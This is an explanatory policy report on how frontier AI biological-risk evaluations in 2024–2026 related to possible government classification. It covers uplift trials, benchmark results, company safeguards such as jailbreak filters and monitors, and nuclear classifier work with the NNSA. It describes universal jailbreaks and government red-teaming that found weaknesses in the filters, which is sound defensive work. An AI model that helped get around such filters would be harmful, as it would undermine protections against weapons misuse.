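The White House (2024) set out the plans for classified testing in a national security memorandum issued on 24 October. A classified annex covered matters such as countering adversaries' use of AI. The public part assigned frontier model testing to the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks included assessing whether models could "accelerate development of biological and/or chemical weapons", according to Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The institute would share its findings with the President's national security adviser, other agencies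 and the developer before the model's release. Testing was voluntary for the companies, according to Lawfare. Two companies had signed testing agreements that August.

For biology, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute also had 210 days to produce a "roadmap for future classified evaluations" of how far advanced models could create or worsen deliberate biological threats. The Center for Health Security (2024), a research centre at Johns Hopkins University, quotes the order, which required the roadmap to set out the "scope, scale, and priority" of those evaluations and safeguards so that no one would mistake them for "offensive capability development". The safeguards address a real problem, because other countries could mistake a government's secret tests of how well an AI system can help make a pathogen for a weapons programme. *Cybersecurity Implications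 of the First-Ever U.S. National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence*, from the R Street Institute, explains that the roadmap also covered chemical threats.

Nuclear testing was further along than biological and chemical testing. The memorandum told the Department of Energy to develop the ability to test models systematically for nuclear and radiological risks, with both classified and unclassified facilities. For biological and chemical risks, it called for a plan for future tests. According to Lawfare, Homeland Security had the main responsibility for these tests, while the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* describes the department's nuclear security agency as coordinating them across the government.

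Although the memorandum included plans for classified tests, the government meant to handle the publication of outside research by persuasion, an approach closer to the one officials had used with the bird flu papers. The memorandum directed the National Science Foundation and other agencies to bring universities and scientific publishers together to write best practices for publishing biological and chemical AI models, data sets and methods, according to the American Institute of Physics.

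The memorandum outlasted the Biden administration, but it is unclear by how long. It was written to fulfil a requirement in Executive Order 14110, and the order that revoked 14110 also told the new national security adviser to review every national security memorandum from the Biden years. The biological roadmap was due on 22 May 2025, four months into Trump's term. The agencies had to submit it to the national security adviser but not to the public, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they finished it.

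### The case for the forecast

Put together from these sources, the best argument that biological uplift would lead to classification runs roughly like this:

1. Models keep getting better at biology until one of them gives serious help to novices. Amodei expected this by 2025 or 2026.
2. The government finds out early, because the company has to report its tests or because the AI Safety Institute tests the model before release.
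3. Government scientists check the result. They draw on secret knowledge from biodefence work, so their tests are classified and the results belong to the government.
4. Officials now have a classified finding that a commercial product helps people make a weapon of mass destruction. No one can recall the weights after a theft or an open release, so officials insist on the protections they would use for any other dangerous secret, starting with clearances and isolated computers.
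5. Guarding one model achieves little if other companies can build the same thing from published methods. Officials therefore seek control over the research as well, through contracts or through a statute like the one Congress passed for nuclear data in 1946.

This argument is stronger than the bird flu precedent might suggest, because frontier AI is easier to guard than flu research. By the end of 2024 the government also had a reporting requirement in force and was planning classified tests. It had no comparable plan to require clearances for company engineers or to make privately funded research secret. Either step would have needed the companies' agreement or, most likely, an act of Congress, and a forecaster had to assume that a finding about biology would be alarming enough to produce one or the other.

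### Doubts at the time

Some of the doubts concerned the danger itself. In January 2024 the think tank RAND published an experiment in which teams planned biological attacks, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. It found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. The experiment tested models from 2023, so it was weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it gave officials little reason to act quickly.

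Wasil and colleagues doubted that a warning would reach anyone able to act on it. A junior official might receive an alarming report and not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who lacked the background to see why it mattered. They recommended agreeing in advance on "red-lines" that would trigger an emergency plan.

Researchers at Convergence Analysis thought the government wouldn't need a step as drastic as a secret national project. Unlike nuclear physics in 1940, frontier AI already had more than a trillion dollars of private money and tens of thousands of people behind it, and officials could meet most of their security concerns with lighter measures. The researchers also expected the United States to avoid steps that slowed its own research while China kept going, whereas Aschenbrenner had used the same rivalry to predict secrecy. Secrecy makes a lead harder to steal,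 but it also slows down the people who have the lead. Officials' preference depended on whether they thought theft or delay was the bigger threat, and a test showing that a model helps amateurs with biology is little help in deciding that.

Horowitz objected that nuclear secrecy had failed, since the Soviet Union obtained the bomb's design anyway, including the trigger mechanism. This argument is weaker than it looks when applied to biology, because Soviet intelligence had resources that a lone novice lacks, and a secret can leak to a superpower while staying out of reach for nearly everyone else. The bigger difficulty for biology is that classifying a chatbot would leave the material it draws on publicly available.

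*Superintelligence Strategy* implies another drawback of classification. Hendrycks and colleagues expected rival powers to deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, and they listed transparency into data centres among the measures for keeping this deterrence stable. If a government classified its companies' models, a rival would find it harder to judge what was happening in the data centres, and a nervous rival might assume the worst.

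Fortune reported in July 2024 that Trump's campaign programme included repealing Biden's AI order. Any forecast that the order's reporting duty would lead to classification therefore also depended on who would be president when the reports came in.

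## The high-risk designations of 2025 and the evidence behind them

Anthropic made the first high-risk designation in May 2025, followed by OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in August. Each company said it could no longer be confident that its model was below the threshold in its safety policy, though none said the model had definitely crossed it. All three released their models with extra safeguards.

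The companies set similar thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) applies the "High" level to a model that "could provide meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" and so enable them to create biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) sets the threshold at a model that can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols", substantially increasing the actor's ability to cause mass casualties.

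All three thresholds describe uplift to novices, and none quantifies "significantly" or "meaningful". Anthropic measures that uplift against the tools available in 2023, while Google measures it against using no generative AI.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that its policy requires when a model reaches the CBRN threshold or when the company cannot show that the model is far enough below the threshold. In its announcement, Anthropic said that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections and that it might remove them later. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older, lighter rules.

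Part of the package limits what users can get from the model. Automatic filters scan prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful material, at first only material about biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are prompting tricks that reliably defeat a model's protections. Anthropic also pays people who report such tricks, reviews past conversations with slower and more accurate tools, and exempts some vetted organisations from the filters.

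The rest protects the weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and a limit on outgoing data makes such large files slow to copy. These controls are aimed at criminals and terrorists. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic revised its policy so that ASL-3 security does not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic therefore did not respond to the biology finding by promising protection against the kind of spy Aschenbrenner feared.

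The evidence behind Opus 4's designation was mixed. In the system card, Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A low score on a rule-out test shows that a model is probably safe, because a model that fails basic tasks cannot help an attacker much. Rule-in tests are meant to show that a model is dangerous, and are harder to run because they usually involve human participants. Most of the tests on Opus 4 were rule-out tests, so a high score mostly meant that Anthropic could not rule out that the model was dangerous.

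Anthropic treated a score under 50% on two long virology tasks as ruling out that the model had reached the threshold, and a score over 80% as evidence that it had. Given five attempts, Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. It did better than human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. The alarm level was 27, and two older Claude models had done so on 18. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model over three days. They reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many real attackers.

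### The planning trial

The closest thing to a direct measurement of uplift was a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Anthropic hired participants through two contractors, divided them into groups of eight to ten, and gave them up to two days. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric of the key steps.

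| Group | Average score | Score divided by control score | Ratio Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 | n/a |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.68 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.52 | 2.53 |

The small gaps between the last two columns presumably come from rounding. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Opus 4 was on the acceptable side. With a control score of 25%, a ratio of 2.8 required a score of 70%, and Opus 4 scored seven percentage points lower. Anthropic judged this too close to rule the threshold out.

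That seems right, given how small the groups were. Taken at face value, the ± figures put the control score between 12% and 38% and the Opus 4 score between 50% and 76%, which allows ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. The true ratio is unlikely to be at either end, but a trial this small can't distinguish 2.5 from 2.8.

The upper line, a fivefold ratio, may have been impossible to reach. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, pointed out that five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. Anthropic did not say whether a plan could score more than 100%. If it couldn't, the highest possible ratio against this control group was 4, and no model could have reached the upper line. Anthropic also gave the line as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which Ho and Berg guessed meant the gain divided by the assisted group's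 score. A fivefold ratio gives exactly 0.8 on that formula, so the two figures are probably the same threshold. On the same formula, Opus 4 would score about 0.6.

The ratio compares scores for written plans, so it doesn't mean that someone with Opus 4 is 2.53 times as likely to succeed in a laboratory. Every participant in every group had at least one critical failure, and one wrong step can make a plan useless even if most of the others are right.

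An invented example shows how loosely the two quantities are connected. Suppose a project has five steps that must all succeed, and a model raises the chance of success at each step from 25% to 63%. The chance of completing the project rises from about 0.1% to about 10%, roughly a hundredfold. Now suppose there is a sixth step that requires a manual skill the person lacks and the model can't teach. The chance is then zero with or without the model. A ratio of 2.5 fits both cases, and the trial could not distinguish them because nobody handled any materials.

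Other features of the trial could make its estimate too low or too high. A real attacker could spend months correcting mistakes, while the participants had two days. But the attacker would also have to get past filters that the participants did not face. Anthropic said it was unsure how uplift on a test translated into uplift in the world, and that it relied on a probabilistic model for its estimates. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), published that September, called such trials imperfect proxies but took the higher scores as a sign that a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does, which is about as strong a conclusion as the trial can support.

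### The Virology Capabilities Test

All three companies also used the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity group SecureBio designed. Its questions are about troubleshooting virology experiments and often include a picture of the result. They draw on tacit knowledge, which people pick up at the bench and rarely write down, and the test's designers tried to choose questions that nobody could answer by searching the web. In the version SecureBio recommends, a test-taker gets credit for a question only by selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

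Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-fields, even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, the highest score when Ho and Berg wrote. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each benchmark ten times. On the VCT questions without images, the best score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the experts.

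The model beat virologists at troubleshooting virology on the VCT, which Ho and Berg thought was a better indicator of real danger than the other public benchmarks. However, the VCT only tests answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a later model, states that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material and does not measure whether anyone could carry out a biological attack from start to finish. The comparison with experts also does not show whether a novice would know what to ask or could act on the reply.

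Scores from different companies are hard to compare. Anthropic used the strict format and the 22.1% expert average. Google reported scores on an earlier version of the test with a single correct answer per question. OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio, on which humans averaged 40%.

Anthropic called the VCT saturated, meaning it could no longer usefully separate models, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already outscored the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since 43.8% is far below a perfect score. The disagreement may be mostly about the test's purpose. The VCT could still show which of two models was better, but once a model had beaten the experts, the test could no longer help rule out danger. Anthropic had released Sonnet 3.7 under the lighter rules despite its score, so beating the expert average was not enough for a high-risk designation.

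### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5

On 18 June 2025, before its first designation, OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach the High level in biology, although o3 was still below it. Johannes Heidecke, the company's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that some successors of o3 would probably reach that level. He worried mainly about novices reproducing threats that experts already understood, rather than AI inventing new ones.

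Fortune (2025) reported in July that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, was the first OpenAI product with a High rating for biological risk. In the system card, OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It gave the rating as a precaution because its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of this ability, and a series of small improvements could move a model past the threshold without any one of them looking important.

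The improvements looked small. SecureBio gave the agent ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough literature search. It answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. On 15 VCT questions that o3 usually got wrong, the agent did no better. It scored higher than OpenAI's other models at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, but lower than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version without safeguards. They thought it could substantially help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, although its mistakes could still delay a semi-experienced person by months.

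OpenAI also ran a trial in which people with no background in the field took two one-hour quizzes on making dangerous agents, one with search engines and the other with both search engines and ChatGPT agent. On questions about a toxin, they averaged 44.7% without ChatGPT agent and 50.5% with it. On questions about a bacterium, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. Dividing the score with ChatGPT agent by the score without it, as in Anthropic's trial, gives ratios of about 1.13 for the toxin and 0.98 for the bacterium.

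These numbers do not necessarily contradict Anthropic's 2.53, because the two trials measured different things. OpenAI's participants used a version of the product with its safeguards on, so a low ratio could mean that the safeguards worked, that the model had little to offer, or that an hour was too short. OpenAI also chose a sample size that could detect only a large effect, defined as 0.6 standard deviations. It found no effect that large, but it could have missed a smaller one.

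The High rating required safeguards much like Anthropic's. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed, actionable help on sensitive biology. An automatic monitor checked all traffic in two stages. The first picked out conversations about biology, and the second classified responses as dangerous or safe. On deliberately difficult examples, the second stage caught 84% of the dangerous content, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Heidecke had told Axios that even one failure in 100,000 would be too many. Besides running the monitor, OpenAI banned suspicious accounts and said it might report extreme cases to the police.

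The security of the weights was harder to judge from outside. OpenAI described access controls and monitoring in general terms. *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside critic's review of the system card, criticized the company for not saying whether it met its own High standard for security, and argued that the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it.

When GPT-5 came out in August, OpenAI gave its reasoning version the same rating, again without definitive evidence and as a precaution.

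### Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Google DeepMind's policy has an extra stage of early-warning tests, with an alert threshold set below the danger line. On 1 August 2025 Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works on several lines of reasoning at once, had reached the CBRN alert threshold. Google said it could not rule out that the model had also reached the danger line, and that more study was needed to decide.

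The main evidence was expert opinion. Eight internal and seven external specialists worked through attack scenarios with the model, then estimated how much more likely a motivated attacker would be to succeed and how much time the model would save. They thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches at some stages. Google did not publish the estimates. Independent testers were more cautious in their early results, because the model sometimes made errors that only an expert would notice.

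Google responded to the alert with filters on the model's answers, monitoring with human review of suspicious conversations, and the power to disable accounts. It did not need to increase the security of the model's weights, which already met the level its policy required.

In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that later analysis had confirmed Deep Think was below the danger threshold after all, but it did not include that analysis. Google had meanwhile redefined the threshold to require "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". Under the new policy, the newer Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the lower alert threshold, although it scored higher than Deep Think on a benchmark of practical biology and about the same on the VCT.

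Google said its old policy had put too much weight on a model's knowledge and too little on the harm likely to follow. This is reasonable, since a model with more knowledge of virology is not necessarily more useful to a novice. Google's testers found that Gemini 3 Pro mostly saved people time and left out details they would need. But the company had changed its definition and its testing methods at the same time and kept its attack scenarios private, so an outsider could not tell how much of the change came from the model. Google kept the safeguards in place as a precaution.

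### Epoch AI's criticisms and the case for acting anyway

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight developers in June 2025, before the OpenAI and Google designations, and most of their criticisms also apply to those designations. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google's. Models were quickly overtaking human experts on almost all the public benchmarks. Ho and Berg considered a low score good evidence that a model was safe, but they found a high score very hard to interpret because multiple-choice questions leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult.

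Ho and Berg could say little about the remaining tests because the companies published so few details. Developers may be right to hide a rubric that lists the steps towards a weapon, but it is harder to see why they should hide the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg also pointed out that a company has a reason to test lightly or report too little, since a finding of danger brings extra work and restrictions. They suggested that outside testers might deserve more trust, but those testers published less often and might not get access to new models before release.

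Sceptics of AI-enabled biological weapons argue that the hard parts are physical, such as practical skill and a well-equipped laboratory that goes unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought this objection had some force but was probably overstated, partly because many people already have access to laboratories. None of these tests could settle the question, which would take trials with real laboratory work. Anthropic had run only a small one in 2024, with eight participants and no sign of uplift.

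Testing was also uneven across the industry. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's July comparison of seven developers, credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial. Ho and Berg found no published biological evaluations from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. A developer that doesn't test has no results on which to base a designation, so the lack of one is weak evidence that its models were safer. A government that relied on these announcements would have learned most about the companies that tested most thoroughly.

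Despite their doubts, Ho and Berg concluded that Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The published tests made it plausible that a model could enable an amateur to build a weapon, though they were not strong evidence of it, and nobody had good evidence against it.

The developers made similar arguments. Anthropic said that working out a model's status takes longer as the model approaches the threshold, so waiting for a clear answer would mean either delaying the release or releasing the model without protection. It also wanted to practise running the safeguards before it was certain it needed them. In its September post, Anthropic called a biological attack a low-probability, high-impact event, acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk, and argued for precaution partly because a virus could spread far beyond its first target. OpenAI said it was unacceptable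 to wait to see whether an attack happened before deciding how much protection was enough.

This is a good argument for filters, which use some computing power and inconvenience some biologists but can be switched off if they turn out to be unnecessary. It is a weaker argument for a secrecy order, because Executive Order 13526 prohibits classifying information when there is significant doubt about the need to do so.

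### Chemical weapons and unpublished results

The designations nominally covered chemical weapons, but the published evidence was almost entirely about biology. Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own on Opus 4 and relied on analysis by the British and American government AI institutes. OpenAI's rating covers a joint "Biological and Chemical" category, but the company prioritized biological tests and used them as the indicator for both, reasoning that a biological attack could be more severe. Google reported Deep Think's scores on a multiple-choice chemistry benchmark but left more in-depth chemical questions to outside testers. Its summary of their interim results didn't separate chemistry from the rest. Nobody published a chemical counterpart to the Opus 4 planning trial in support of these designations.

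The companies kept much of their evidence secret and published only the scores they considered safe to release. Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results, along with the attack scenarios it considered most important, but shared its complete assessment with its outside testers. OpenAI published a summary of its safeguards report and withheld details that might help an attacker.

The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration had tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks since February 2024. To protect sensitive nuclear information, the agency withheld the test details from Anthropic and gave it only high-level metrics and guidance. Anthropic published none of the results.

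## How governments responded to the 2025 designations

After the 2025 designations, officials mostly relied on voluntary testing and on plans to screen orders for synthetic DNA. No government is known to have classified a commercial model, its weights or a company's test results, though such a decision could itself be secret. But the companies kept selling access to their models and left their system cards online, so anything officials did classify had probably never been public.

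### Testing by agreement

On 3 June 2025, twelve days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the AI Safety Institute, the U.S. government's main AI testing body, and renamed it CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) did not mention Opus 4. It gave CAISI the task of testing models for "demonstrable risks", including biosecurity and chemical weapons, and said CAISI would work through voluntary agreements with developers. Lutnick complained in the statement that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security".

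CAISI's job was to lead "unclassified evaluations". Officials had a choice about whether to classify the results, because results produced by a government body meet the ownership condition in Executive Order 13526, unlike a company's own results. Unclassified results can still be withheld from the public. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, but it gave no results.

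Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with the institute when they made their designations. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the original August 2024 agreements, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated them, and a spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) said they were continuing. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, nine months after Google reported that it could not rule out danger from Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

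Developers often give CAISI versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what the model itself can do. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which the institute set up in November 2024 to carry out the October 2024 memorandum. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and ten Energy Department laboratories. The taskforce's subjects include chemical and biological security, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026.

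Some of these agencies hold classified knowledge about weapons, so a thorough test might have to be classified too. NIST said the May 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments". Eleven months earlier, Lutnick had mentioned only unclassified tests. The change may be smaller than it looks, because Lutnick's statement didn't stop other agencies from running classified tests. NIST also didn't specify which risks the classified tests would cover.

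The best-documented government work on the designated models was quite open. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI and the British AI Security Institute tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and found weaknesses, and the company used these findings to improve the filters. OpenAI published a similar account of the British institute's tests of the biological safeguards on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) referred readers to both companies' posts, which suggests that officials were not trying to keep the subject secret.

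### Rules for buying DNA

The other main US policy dealt with laboratory materials. A would-be attacker with good instructions may still need to buy synthetic DNA, and the companies that make it can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening works whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a textbook, and it doesn't require making a model secret.

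President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, on 5 May 2025, 17 days before Anthropic's designation, so it cannot have been a response. The order is mainly about experiments that make pathogens more harmful or easier to spread, and it does not mention AI. It required agencies to stop paying for such work in China and other countries with weak oversight, and to suspend it in the United States until a new policy was ready. It also gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework for DNA screening.

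Under the order, institutions that receive federal money would have to report dangerous research. The government would publish details of these research programmes, including ones it had stopped, unless this would harm national security or legitimate intellectual property. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal life-science grants for up to five years. For privately funded research, the order only asked OSTP for a strategy within 180 days, along with a proposal for new legislation if existing powers fell short.

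The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with its first High rating. *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins's commentary for the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, lists the plan's provisions on biology. Institutions with federal research funding would have to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. OSTP would bring suppliers and officials together to work out how suppliers could share data about suspicious customers. CAISI would lead the testing of frontier models for national security risks. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a hearing briefing paper from the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, specifies that these risks include chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and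 explosive weapons.

Hopkins welcomed most of this but worried that CAISI would use up its limited budget on lesser dangers by copying the many biological tests that developers were already running. She wanted CAISI to start from the worst outcomes, above all a pandemic, and work back to the capabilities that could cause them. She also distinguished chatbots, which mainly increase the number of people who could make a known pathogen, from specialised biological models, which might help someone design a worse one. She considered very few specialised models dangerous enough to need CAISI's attention.

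The plan also encouraged open-source and open-weight AI, which seems inconsistent with any intention to make frontier models secret. The administration evidently wanted American commercial models to be widely distributed. The plan did call for technical standards for high-security data centres, but these were meant to protect the government's own sensitive AI work from foreign states.

The new DNA policy was very late. OSTP's 90-day deadline passed on 3 August 2025. The old framework's requirements for federally funded buyers had been due to take effect on 26 April, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, but nine days later the President ordered the framework's replacement. A notice on *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a web page from the health department's preparedness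 office (ASPR), said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. In a letter to OSTP's director dated 24 June 2026, published by his office (2026), Senator Jon Ossoff wrote that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new version existed.

The White House issued the replacement DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes that it came 15 months late and binds only recipients of federal research money. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made designations shortly before or after the original deadline, but these don't seem to have sped up the policy. If the findings had badly frightened the government, it would probably have moved faster on a measure it had already ordered.

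### The biosecurity staff cuts

A staff shortage may explain part of the delay. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats*, summarising an August 2026 Washington Post investigation, reports that a team of about 30 worked on biological security by the end of the Biden administration. The team coordinated the agencies that deal with biological hazards and gave scientific advice to senior officials. Trump's administration cut the team when he returned to office, and at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

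The administration also closed the National Security Council's health security unit and the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, though it reopened the latter in spring 2026. It broke up the parts of the Department of Homeland Security and of the office overseeing the intelligence agencies which had dealt with biological threats. A White House official told the Washington Post that the administration's commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing" and pointed to the Action Plan, but did not answer questions about staffing.

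The team's removal came at the start of Trump's term, so it was not a reaction to any designation. CAISI and the national laboratories could still measure what a model knew about biology, but fewer people had the job of telling senior officials what the results meant and which agency should act on them. Wasil and colleagues had worried in 2024 that an alarming finding would reach someone who did not know what to do with it, and the cuts made that more likely.

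Officials and companies also saw AI as a way to defend against biological weapons. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts in July 2025, the month of its first High rating, but the meeting was about using its systems for biodefence, according to The Jerusalem Post.

President Trump took a similar view at the United Nations that September, telling other leaders that AI could help prevent disasters caused by biological weapons. He proposed an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. The 1972 treaty bans such weapons but has no inspectorate. Other countries would have to trust the system, and they would have little reason to if the United States kept all of its workings secret.

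### Nuclear weapons questions

Nuclear weapons were the exception, because born-secret law already covered their design. In biology, Anthropic could write its own questions, hire consultants to grade the answers and publish the scores. A company testing its model on bomb design would need to know the right answers, most of which are secret. Even a list of the model's correct answers might contain Restricted Data.

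The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) therefore did the testing itself. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that by April 2024 NNSA staff were trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and that they later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They worked in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model. The models did not become classified as a result, and Anthropic continued to sell them to the public.

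After a year of this, the agency and the company began to build a program that could recognise worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Such a program is known as a classifier because it sorts text into categories; the word has nothing to do with secrecy. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the result in August 2025. The two sides had divided the work so that neither had to hand over what it was protecting:

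1. NNSA kept its classified material and drew up a list of signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
2. Anthropic turned the list into a detector. It did not show NNSA its customers' conversations. Instead, it generated artificial ones from examples that the agency supplied.
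3. NNSA checked whether the detector had labelled the artificial conversations correctly, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

Anthropic reported that in a preliminary test the detector caught 94.8% of weapons queries, raised no false alarms, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were weapons queries. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300, which leaves roughly 80 harmless prompts. Zero false alarms on 80 prompts is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 4%, which would be far too high for real traffic, where nearly every conversation is harmless.

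Anthropic found false alarms once it began monitoring a share of real conversations. News from the Middle East prompted people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the detector flagged some of their conversations. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified these as harmless. The detector also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. The detector was an experimental addition to the company's other safeguards, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

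The nuclear filter for Claude is probably the most informative 2025 case for forecasting classification. Officials had much stronger legal powers over nuclear information than over biology, and a year of secret test results, and they used both to write material they could share. They needed Anthropic's help because only Anthropic could put a filter on Claude. But neither side has disclosed whether Claude ever produced real weapon design data, so the case can't show what officials would do if a model did.

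### Britain, the European Union and China

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests frontier models for chemical and biological misuse, cyber attacks and other dangers, and tries to break their safeguards. It has no power to block a release. It publishes research, testing software and some results. In late 2024 it and its American counterpart published joint reports on named models, including their performance in biology, but in other publications it has given results without naming the models. It keeps many test details confidential, partly so that developers can't tailor models to the tests, and withholds results that are commercially or nationally sensitive.

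Under British government policy, all information that officials create or handle has a classification, and the lowest level, "Official", covers most routine business. The institute's unpublished results are therefore automatically at least Official, but there is no public sign that the 2025 designations led the government to classify them as Secret or Top Secret.

The European Union made confidential reporting part of its ordinary regulation. The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and to send the Commission's AI Office a report with their test results and reasons for considering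 the risk acceptable. They need to publish a summary only where this would help assess or reduce the risk, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal trade secrets.

The AI Act requires officials to keep these reports confidential, but the company may still publish its own results. National security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, and the Act gives the Commission no power to classify a private company's research.

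The Act's duties for general-purpose models also began a little late for the first designations, on 2 August 2025. Developers of models already on the market, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had two more years to comply. GPT-5 came out five days after the duties began, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year.

Much less is known about China. Its state secrets law covers science and technology, and the authorities don't have to announce what they classify. Public documents suggest that officials knew about the problem and had not stopped public discussion of it. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published tests of Chinese and foreign models and said it could not rule out that most of them were in its middle risk zone for biology and chemistry. In September, a government-backed framework for AI safety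 listed the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons among the risks. Chinese companies continued to publish the weights of their leading models that summer.

Officials rarely linked their responses to a particular model, so the table pairs designations with government actions mostly by date. The last row covers the nuclear work, which was not a response to a designation.

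| Designation | Official response | Did anything become classified? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | US and British testing of its safeguards before release; CAISI's new role 12 days after release | Nothing known |
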